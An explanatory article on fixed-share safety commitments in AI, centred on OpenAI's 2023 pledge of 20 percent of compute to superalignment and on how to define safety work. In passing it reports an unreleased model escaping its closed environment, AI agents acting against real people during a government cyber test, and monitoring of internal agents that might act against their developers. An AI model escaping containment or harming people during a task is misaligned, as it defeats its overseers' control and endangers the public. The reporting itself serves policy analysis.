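# Fixed shares for safety: commitments of compute, staff and money in AI and other engineering industries

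## What a fixed-ratio safety commitment consists of

A fixed-ratio safety commitment is a promise or rule that a stated share of some resource will go to safety. In artificial intelligence (AI), the resource is usually computing capacity, though it can also be money or staff. In the best-known case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the research team never received it. Scientists outside the companies have asked for larger shares. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for the US government to make a minimum share compulsory. Other fields adopted fixed shares earlier. Some public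 research programmes reserve part of their budget for ethics or safety, and some countries require builders to set aside part of a project's cost for preventing accidents.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. It requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity. A common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one such chip, a graphics processing unit, running for one hour. An hour on a new chip can do the work of several on an old one, so a total in raw GPU-hours can be misleading. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which calls for companies to publish how they use their compute, therefore proposes converting all chips into a single unit, such as the equivalent of Nvidia's H100.

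In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of AI regulation, the economist Li Gan sets out an AI developer's three main uses of compute: inference, capability research and safety research. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. Capability research makes models more able, by training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, or makes their risks better understood. It covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing. All three uses need the same chips, so chip time spent on safety research is unavailable for serving customers or developing the next model.

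Dual-use work improves both safety and the product. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Companies also run protective measures, such as programs that watch for misuse. Their running cost is safeguard overhead, not research, but the two can be confused when the percentages match. In August 2026 OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This does not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise of the same percentage, because that promise was for research into how to control future models.

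### The six parts, on an invented pledge

Suppose that a company called Larkfield, which does not exist, publishes the following. In each calendar year from 2027 to 2030, at least 15 percent of its research compute, counted in GPU-hours, will go to safety research as an annex defines it. An outside auditor will publish the figure every March. If the figure falls short, Larkfield will start no large training run until it has made up the difference. The pledge has six parts:

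1. The resource is compute, in GPU-hours.
2. What counts as safety is whatever the annex lists: say alignment, interpretability and testing, but not safeguard overhead.
3. The base, meaning the total against which Larkfield measures its safety work, is research compute.
4. The share is 15 percent, as a minimum.
5. The period is each calendar year, four times over.
6. The check is the auditor's figure, and the remedy is the halt on training.

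Newspapers will print the 15 percent, but how much safety research it requires depends on the pledge's other terms. Suppose Larkfield has 100 million GPU-hours in 2027 and uses 50 million for research, 40 million for customers and 4 million for safeguards, leaving 6 million idle. The pledge, which is based on research compute, then requires 7.5 million hours of safety research. If the base were all compute, it would require 15 million. If the base stayed the same but the annex's list included safeguards, Larkfield would need only another 3.5 million hours, because its misuse monitors already use 4 million. The base makes a smaller difference in Dean and Larsen's specimen disclosure, where research that does not advance capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of research compute.

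The period can matter even more. If Larkfield's compute doubles every year, its research will use 50, 100, 200 and then 400 million hours. A pledge of 15 percent "over four years" would total 112.5 million hours. The company could provide none of this until 2030 and then meet the whole pledge with 28 percent of that year's research compute, so nobody could show before the last year that it had broken the pledge.

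A pledge could cover resources other than compute. The research group Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and a pledge could be a share of any of these or of the total. Work that needs many people and few chips would count for much more under a pledge of staff than under a pledge of GPU-hours.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) has the auditor check both that the company divides its visible compute as it claims and that it runs no other compute out of sight. If Larkfield did capability research on a hidden cluster of chips, its books could correctly show 15 percent of visible compute going to safety while the share of its total compute was lower. A pledge with a check but no remedy may still be worth having, but it relies entirely on the company's fear of embarrassment.

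### Pledges, proposals, laws and observations

Percentages for safety come from four different kinds of statement, though people quote them as if they were all the same kind. A voluntary pledge, such as OpenAI's, is a company's promise about its own resources. A proposal is someone else's view of what companies should do. In October 2023, as VentureBeat reported, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other experts made a nonbinding request that companies and governments devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

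A legally required share is binding, and is usually enforced with inspections and penalties. South Korea, for example, requires construction budgets to include a set percentage for accident prevention. When a government reserves part of its own spending for one purpose, the reserved part is usually called a set-aside. None of the AI cases is a legal requirement yet, though the AI Futures Project has proposed that the government require a minimum share by law.

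An observed ratio is calculated after the resources have been used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as public information, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The 6 percent is a measurement of one week rather than a target, so Anthropic would not break a promise if the share were 5 percent in another week.

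The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) asks AI companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The post bases this share on nuclear power, where, by its account, safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. That is weak evidence for how much AI companies should devote to safety, because the nuclear industry has different regulators and hazards.

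### Promising an amount or a result instead

A company could promise a fixed sum instead of a fixed share, but in an industry growing as fast as AI, the sum would soon be worth far less than the share. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the company had promised $43 million a year for safety compute in 2023, that would have been a tenth of its compute spending at the time, but only about 0.1 percent of its spending rate three years later. A promise of one tenth would have grown to about $4 billion a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year.

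This holds only if the base grows too. A share of a fixed base is a fixed amount, and OpenAI's pledge had a fixed base because it referred to compute "secured to date". If Larkfield had tied its pledge to its 2027 research compute, it would still have to provide 7.5 million hours in 2030, which would by then be under 2 percent of its research compute.

The other alternative is an outcome standard, which requires a company to show a certain level of safety whatever that costs. Aviation has one. The AI Futures Project cites the US limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft, a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour, and gives as its own example for AI a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. (Existential risk here means the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and possibly its extinction.)

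Nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, if a rule fixes the shares of compute, new capabilities arrive on the same dates however well safety research works, but the level of danger varies. If a rule instead sets a ceiling on the danger, the dates vary. One such ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments rather than measurement, but the trade-off between a known schedule and a limit on risk does not depend on them.

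### The case for shares and the case against

The argument for a fixed share is that compliance is easier to check, because the use of compute leaves records. An outcome standard needs somebody who can measure the outcome, and at present no one can say with much confidence whether an AI company is running a monthly risk of 1 percent or 5 percent. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best regime in principle but would introduce it last, because it needs more preparation and competent assessors. Companies would press those assessors for favourable verdicts, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share applies to every company alike, and a breach is easier to prove. It might also support research whose benefits lie years ahead, which a limit on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund.

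Another argument for a fixed share is based on competition. A company that gives up chips for safety on its own gives its rivals an advantage. If all of them give up the same fraction, each loses something, but none falls behind the others as a result. This is a good argument for a common rule but a much weaker one for a single company's pledge, which doesn't reduce the temptation to fall short.

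The most obvious objection is that a share measures effort, not results. Larkfield could spend its 15 percent on bad research and still meet its commitment. A fixed share can even increase the danger if the research fails. In Gan's example, minimum shares for customers and for safety leave capability research with 7.7 percent of compute. If the safety research yields no knowledge, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. A share also doesn't count precautions other than research, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved.

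A minimum for safety also doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Larkfield could take the hours from its customers and leave capability research untouched. People who mainly want slower development therefore propose a limit on capability work instead. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping it at 15 percent of compute, leaving the rest for customers and safety research.

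The more practical worry is relabelling, because a company with a safety quota has a reason to apply the word "safety" loosely. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and the company will always know more than the regulator about the proportions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to get around it. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. The worry concerns the main advantage of fixed shares, their simplicity, since a percentage is simple to check only after someone has separated two kinds of research that often share the same code and staff.

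The ratio may also be wrong. If it is too low, a company that would have done more can use the quota as a reason to stop there, and if it is too high, chips go to projects that do not deserve them. The AI Futures Project suggests 25 percent, but would start at around 5 percent, which is low enough to do no harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. It would raise the share once the rules seemed to work. Starting low is sensible, and it implies that the 25 percent figure is a guess.

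The main AI cases up to December 2026 are these:

| Date | Author | Resource | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Compute secured by that date | 20 percent, over four years | Voluntary pledge; never met, according to Kahn's sources |
| October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton and 22 others | AI research budgets of companies and governments | At least one third | Proposal |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | All compute of leading AI companies | At least 25 percent, after a pilot at 5 to 20 | Proposal for a legal minimum |
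| August 2026 | OpenAI | Compute for safety monitoring | About 20 percent overhead | Company's figure for a running cost, not research |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | AI research compute | About 6 percent, in one week of July | Observed ratio |
| November 2026 | Larsen and Dean | Compute for capability work | At most 15 percent | Proposal for a cap |
| November 2026 | ptd | Compute | 25 percent once models reach a set capability score, rising later | Proposal on a forum |

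## Judging a pledge: OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

OpenAI made its pledge in July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment. The team gave itself four years to work out how to make a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people, do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment.

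The Superalignment team's research plan needed a lot of compute. The standard way of aligning a model relies on people rating its answers, which stops working once people can no longer follow what the model is doing. The team wanted to use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, and to automate the search for faults inside a model. Eventually it hoped to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. This work can use almost any amount of compute, which Leike gave as the reason for the commitment in an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

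Leike also clarified some terms that the announcement had left open. He told Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the compute "secured" meant everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order. When Wiblin remarked that the new team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike objected that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Another team, he said, might scale up a method that Superalignment had developed and use much of the allocation. He had been less precise with Filan, saying that the 20 percent would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". These remarks matter to the later dispute because Leike had the most to gain from a promise to the team alone, and he made them before the dispute began.

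Many people took the pledge to be bigger than it was. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Leike himself that "20% of compute is not a small amount", and Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI was giving the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. Both left out the limit "secured to date". One of Wiblin's listeners noticed the limit within weeks and asked whether the 20 percent might end up small beside OpenAI's future compute. Leike replied that the right comparison was with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, which the pledge would multiply by much more than three. That may well have been true, but it didn't address the listener's question about future compute.

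### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned a few days later. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Kahn reported in Fortune the following week that OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter, and his half-dozen sources said that Superalignment's budget never came close to the promised level. Researchers can ask for extra chips between budget meetings, which the company calls "flex" compute, but the leadership routinely refused Superalignment's repeated requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. In December 2023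 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman came back, but Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to win an argument about chips. Another source disputed this and said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the shortage began only after the boardroom fight, OpenAI may have meant its promise and then let office politics override it, but if the team was short from the first weeks, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise.

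Anonymous sources deserve some caution, particularly when they are close to a team that has just lost its funding. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike complained under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly with thanks and a plan to do more testing of models under development. Nothing Kahn quotes from their reply contradicts Leike's complaint about compute.

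In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), it drew on memos in which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, had recorded what they saw as deceptions. The memos are a reason to ask OpenAI for records instead of assurances, but the alleged deceptions don't establish how much compute OpenAI gave to safety work.

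Sutskever also testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he called the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", but this doesn't show how much compute the work got. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its pledge on compute.

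### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. Over four years, it could have meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent each year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

The first two differ by a factor of four because "compute" can mean a capacity, like the output of a power station, or a quantity, like the electricity the station delivers in a year. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 capacity, then a fifth of those machines (or their equivalent) should work on the problem for all four years. If it promised a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, the problem would get a quarter as much computing.

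Either way, the pledged compute quickly becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total. If the company's capacity in July 2023 is 100 units and triples every year, it has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years of the pledge. That is a total of 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year.

| Reading | Units in each of the four years | Total unit-years | Share of all compute over the period |
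|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of 2023 capacity every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2 percent |
| 5 percent of 2023 capacity every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 2 percent for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent of each year's own capacity | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20 percent |

The last row shows the promise many people thought they had heard, but the words "secured to date" rule it out. It is ten times as large as the first row and forty times as large as the second. The 14 units at the end of the third row look like a large effort, but they would be only about half a percent of that year's compute, so a company growing this fast has a strong incentive to deliver the pledged compute late.

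Tripling is close to what happened. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024, with 1.9 projected for 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the first two figures as year-end values. A fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 40 megawatts, about 2 percent of the capacity projected for the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year. At that rate the four-year total would be 8,500 unit-years, and 20 units a year would be less than 1 percent of that.

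Leike's remark about purchase orders supports a higher estimate. Suppose that orders OpenAI had already placed by July 2023 accounted for the whole rise to 300 units in the second year. The pledge would then cover 20 units in the first year and 60 in each of the others. The total would be 200 unit-years, or 5 percent of all the compute, two and a half times the most generous figure for a base of 100. Outsiders can't tell how accurate this estimate is without knowing what OpenAI had on order.

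Delivering most of the compute late could have been an honest plan. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. He told Filan that he wanted to spend about two years finding the right techniques and a third year mostly finishing the automated researcher, which would have left the heaviest use of chips for the end. A schedule like the one in the third row might have suited the research if OpenAI had adopted it openly and let the team plan around it. But according to the source, the team never learned which schedule it was on, and meanwhile the leadership was refusing its requests. Yet in the summer of 2023, Leike had been "pretty confident" that with a good plan he could get more than the 20 percent.

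### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. In the letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), they first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

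Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied within two weeks. Outlets such as NDTV reported that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, but Kwon's wording was more careful. He wrote that in July 2023 OpenAI had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources it had secured by then, to be provided "over a multi-year period". He added that OpenAI had meant the promise from the start to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than the work of a single team.

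The company-wide reading that Kwon gave the senators has some support in earlier statements. In its announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike told Wiblin much the same. In a safety update dated the same day as Kahn's article, OpenAI (2024) also said that safety work had always happened across the company.

Kwon did change what the compute was for, from superintelligence alignment to "AI safety". When OpenAI made the pledge in 2023, it said the new team's work would come on top of its existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks, all of which fall under "AI safety". The difference is large, because Leike had told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models probably involved more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds. If their compute counts,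 OpenAI could have met part of its pledge with work it was already doing. The senators had asked about "research on AI safety", however, so Kwon was answering in their terms.

Kwon's version also replaces the deadline of four years from July 2023 with a "multi-year period" that has no fixed end. The senators had asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but in his answer on the pledge he gave no figure for the compute it had provided so far.

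OpenAI may well be keeping the commitment as Kwon described it. If safety work of every kind took 3 percent of the company's compute throughout the four years, it would use 120 unit-years in the example above, 50 percent more than the 80 required in the first row. But a company could do this without moving any compute to the problem for which OpenAI made the promise.

### The six parts applied

The 20 percent share is the only one of the six parts of a commitment that OpenAI specified unambiguously. It named compute as the resource but never said whether it would count chips or computing power.

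OpenAI defined what counts as safety better than one might expect. It named a purpose and listed the research it had in mind, such as AI-assisted checking of other AI systems, interpretability, and tests on models deliberately trained to misbehave, so a reader can use the list to rule things out. The definition is weaker on contributions from other teams, which cover everything from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment". A good deal of ordinary product work could fit that description.

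The base is the compute as of July 2023, but OpenAI did not publish its size. The period runs to July 2027 without milestones, so the three schedules Kahn's source offered all fit the wording. OpenAI provided no way to check whether it kept the pledge and no remedy if it didn't. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its research goal, "we have to tell the public", but OpenAI made no similar promise about the compute.

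The evidence is strongest on what happened to the team, which never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Ten months with little compute don't by themselves break a four-year promise, because OpenAI could have been planning to provide more later, but it can't provide compute to a team it has disbanded.

OpenAI's remaining defence is that it never promised the compute to the team. The full announcement and Leike's own words to Wiblin can be read that way. The defence is harder to reconcile with the short version that Wiblin read out on the podcast, in which OpenAI said in one sentence that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort". It is fair to say that OpenAI broke the promise as the team's supporters understood it, though it can still argue that it did not break the literal wording.

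Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company as a whole kept the pledge. Kahn's sources knew about Superalignment's budget, but what they told him doesn't account for every other group's. If OpenAI kept to the 2023 wording at a steady 20 percent a year, other groups must have used close to a fifth of the 2023 capacity on superintelligence alignment while the team set up for that work was short of compute. This seems unlikely but possible, and under the reading that lets OpenAI provide most of the compute late, it would not yet have needed to use nearly so much. The evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI broke its 20 percent pledge only with respect to its Superalignment team.

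### What OpenAI could still show before July 2027

In December 2026 the pledge has about seven months left. In the example, OpenAI has 2,700 units in the final year, which gives it 1,575 unit-years between now and July. Even if it had used no compute on the problem so far, it could still supply all 80 unit-years with about 5 percent of its remaining compute, or 20 unit-years with a little over 1 percent. Only the strict reading, which requires 20 units in each year, would be impossible to meet, because compute used in 2027 cannot make up for a shortfall in 2024.

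To prove that it is upholding its commitment, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, including orders, and how much it has given to superintelligence alignment in each year since, all in a stated unit. It would also need to list the projects it had counted, so that outsiders could compare them with the purpose it announced in 2023. An audit would make these figures more convincing, and OpenAI could ask one of the outside assessors already on its premises to do it. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

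The records may be hard to reconstruct. Since 2024 OpenAI has also dissolved its AGI (artificial general intelligence) readiness team and its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2026 it folded safety work back into research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time. In a note to staff quoted by The Next Web, the executive Mark Chen argued that integration would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. That may be true, but when the same people work on safety and on the next model, it is harder to tell which of their chip-hours count towards the pledge.

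Some of OpenAI's recent spending might count. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model had escaped from the closed environment where the company was running it. Any of those resources that went into research on controlling systems more capable than people would fit the 2023 pledge. The compute for the new monitoring that Constantin described would not, though it could fit Kwon's version.

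## Deciding what counts as safety work

When Kwon told the senators that OpenAI's pledge was for "AI safety" in general, the percentage stayed the same but more kinds of work could count towards it. Other companies could do the same. In Dean and Larsen's specimen disclosure, 4 percent of compute goes to research that doesn't advance capabilities, 4 percent to misuse classifiers and 64 percent to capability research. A company with those figures could report a safety share of 4 percent, or 8 percent if it counted the classifiers. If it also classed an eighth of its capability research as dual-use and counted that too, it could report 16 percent without changing how it used its compute.

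A company can usually overstate its safety share without outright lying, because so much of its work could arguably count as safety. US auditors found this kind of generous labelling when they reviewed federal spending on nanotechnology safety. Whoever writes a pledge therefore has to decide in advance which borderline work counts, and anyone judging the pledge has to find out how the company made those decisions.

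### Research that also improves the product

Training a model to follow instructions is probably the borderline case that involves the most compute. It is a form of alignment, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists similar work among the company's safeguards, including training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. But customers also want an obedient and honest model, and a company would pay for most of this training even if it had no interest in safety.

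In a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Tan guesses that AI companies have alignment findings they can never publish because the findings are too close to commercial secrets about post-training, the stage at which developers shape a finished model's behaviour. If Tan is right, the projects that are hardest to classify as safety or commercial work will also be the hardest for outsiders to inspect. A pledge could avoid some of this problem by counting only training for behaviour that doesn't help sell the model, such as accepting correction or shutdown.

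Interpretability has a stronger claim, because few customers would pay to know what happens inside a model, and a developer who could read a model's goals would not have to infer them from its behaviour. But the same knowledge can help engineers find out why a model is bad at something and fix it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Lewis Smith and seven co-authors posted in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to problems it could solve directly, with measurable progress. This change probably makes the research more useful for safety, but may also make it more useful for the product. It seems reasonable to count interpretability as safety work by default and then check what the largest projects are for.

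Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, measure a risk without reducing it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) therefore separates "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "safety progress", the ability to develop more capable AI safely. The argument for counting tests as safety work is that companies act on the results. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists testing before release as one of five current safeguards because the results inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

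The tests can also do harm themselves. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the remedies, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. If a company counted both the test and the work of guarding it, the company would get more credit for a more hazardous test. One fair condition would be to count a test only if the company has said beforehand which results would make it delay or change a release.

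### Filters, security, monitoring and policy staff

Misuse filters protect people now, whereas most safety research might protect them later. But the cost of running a filter rises with the number of conversations it checks, so a company that doubled its sales could double its hours of filtering without learning anything new.

Compute used to develop better filters counts as safety research, unlike the compute that runs them every day, which is safeguard overhead. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models judge the safety of each conversation right after replying. The model has already processed the conversation, so the judgment takes only a short extra instruction and a few words of output. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that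 a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

Most other precautions depend on information security, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries about the theft of research methods as well as models, because a thief could use the methods to build something dangerous that their inventor had decided not to build. But an AI developer, like any company, has trade secrets to protect, and would buy a lot of security for purely commercial reasons. A pledge could count only the security that goes beyond ordinary commercial practice, but somebody would have to define ordinary practice. Security currently matters more to a pledge of money or staff than to a pledge of compute, though that could change soon because OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security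 work.

AI companies also monitor the AI agents that write code and run experiments for their own staff. The monitoring is meant to catch a model acting against its developers' wishes, which is close to the danger OpenAI had in mind in 2023. But many of these agents do capability research, and they need more monitoring as they do more of it. A company that counted the monitoring as safety work would therefore get safety credit for doing more capability research. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting on its oversight of agents separately from its allocation of compute.

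Policy staff use almost no compute, so whether to count them hardly matters for a pledge in GPU-hours, but they could make up much of a pledge of headcount or money. Some of them work on what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, which involves drafting rules and negotiating agreements. IFP, a think tank, views safety research broadly and includes work to make society more resilient to AI. But a company's policy staff may also lobby against regulation. A pledge of staff would be more credible if it left out anyone whose job includes lobbying.

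### An attempt to measure the overlap

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace some of these arguments with measurements. The title refers to passing off improvements in capability as progress in safety. The researchers asked whether AI models score better on well-known safety benchmarks simply because the models are more capable.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark,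 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100 percent if they are identical and minus 100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

Some of the results for chat models were as follows. A positive figure means that the more capable models also looked safer.

| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
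| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
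| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table are above that, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this weakness. The negative figures at the bottom of the table mean that the problems those benchmarks measure get worse as models improve.

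How closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy can depend on the formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose one model has 90 percent confidence in each answer and is right 90 percent of the time, while another has 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on yes-or-no questions, the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. Lower is better on this common measure, and its formula also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent between accuracy and the Brier score in language models, but only 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

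The study is a limited guide to pledges because it classified benchmarks, whereas a pledge requires classifying hours of work. A correlation across different models also doesn't show that a particular project is capability research. For example, researchers might use QuALITY to test whether a weak supervisor can get reliable answers from a strong model, and they could make progress without making the strong model more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that researchers can control for capability by comparing methods on the same model, but they thought such conventions too weak to survive commercial pressure. Their example was a test of social bias whose creators included some easy, unambiguous questions purely for contrast. Developers such as Google DeepMind later cited results on those questions as evidence of safety.

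The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and it left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. Their most useful advice for a pledge is that a company should not claim a safety improvement unless safety has improved more than capability. Under that rule, a company that wanted credit for a dual-use project would have to show how much the project improved safety on a model of fixed capability.

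Writers on AI policy have since taken a less exacting approach. In 2026 Westover and Sheffield judged the boundaries too fuzzy for any classification to show whether an activity improves capabilities, so they proposed sorting compute by type of activity. Westover now accepts some overlap as unavoidable and wants companies to do alignment work that doesn't improve capabilities "too much". Westover also uses "safetywashing" more broadly, to describe a system in which auditors approve weak arguments that a model is safe and the company carries on as before.

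### Two definitions from November 2026

Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, published their definitions on the same day as Westover and Sheffield. Larsen had commented on a draft of Westover and Sheffield's proposal. Both pairs were designing a limit on capability work, so they defined capability work and left safety work as part of the remainder.

Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule settles most dual-use cases quickly. Their main examples of capability work are training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering data, and using models internally in any way that supports these activities.

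However, this definition excludes much valuable safety research. Training a model to be honest about its limitations, for example, counts as capability work because it also makes the model more useful. Filtering training data is a particularly awkward case, since GovAI lists it as a safeguard against misuse. A company that removed weapons research from its data could argue that this did not improve the model's capabilities, but it would have to make that argument for each filter.

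Dean and Larsen's standard also varies in strictness. Their general rule covers "any positive capabilities effects", but they describe non-capability research as having "minimal" side benefits for capabilities, and for internal use of models they ask whether those benefits are "significant". Two readers could classify the same project differently and both quote the proposal in support. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains using compute it has classed as something else.

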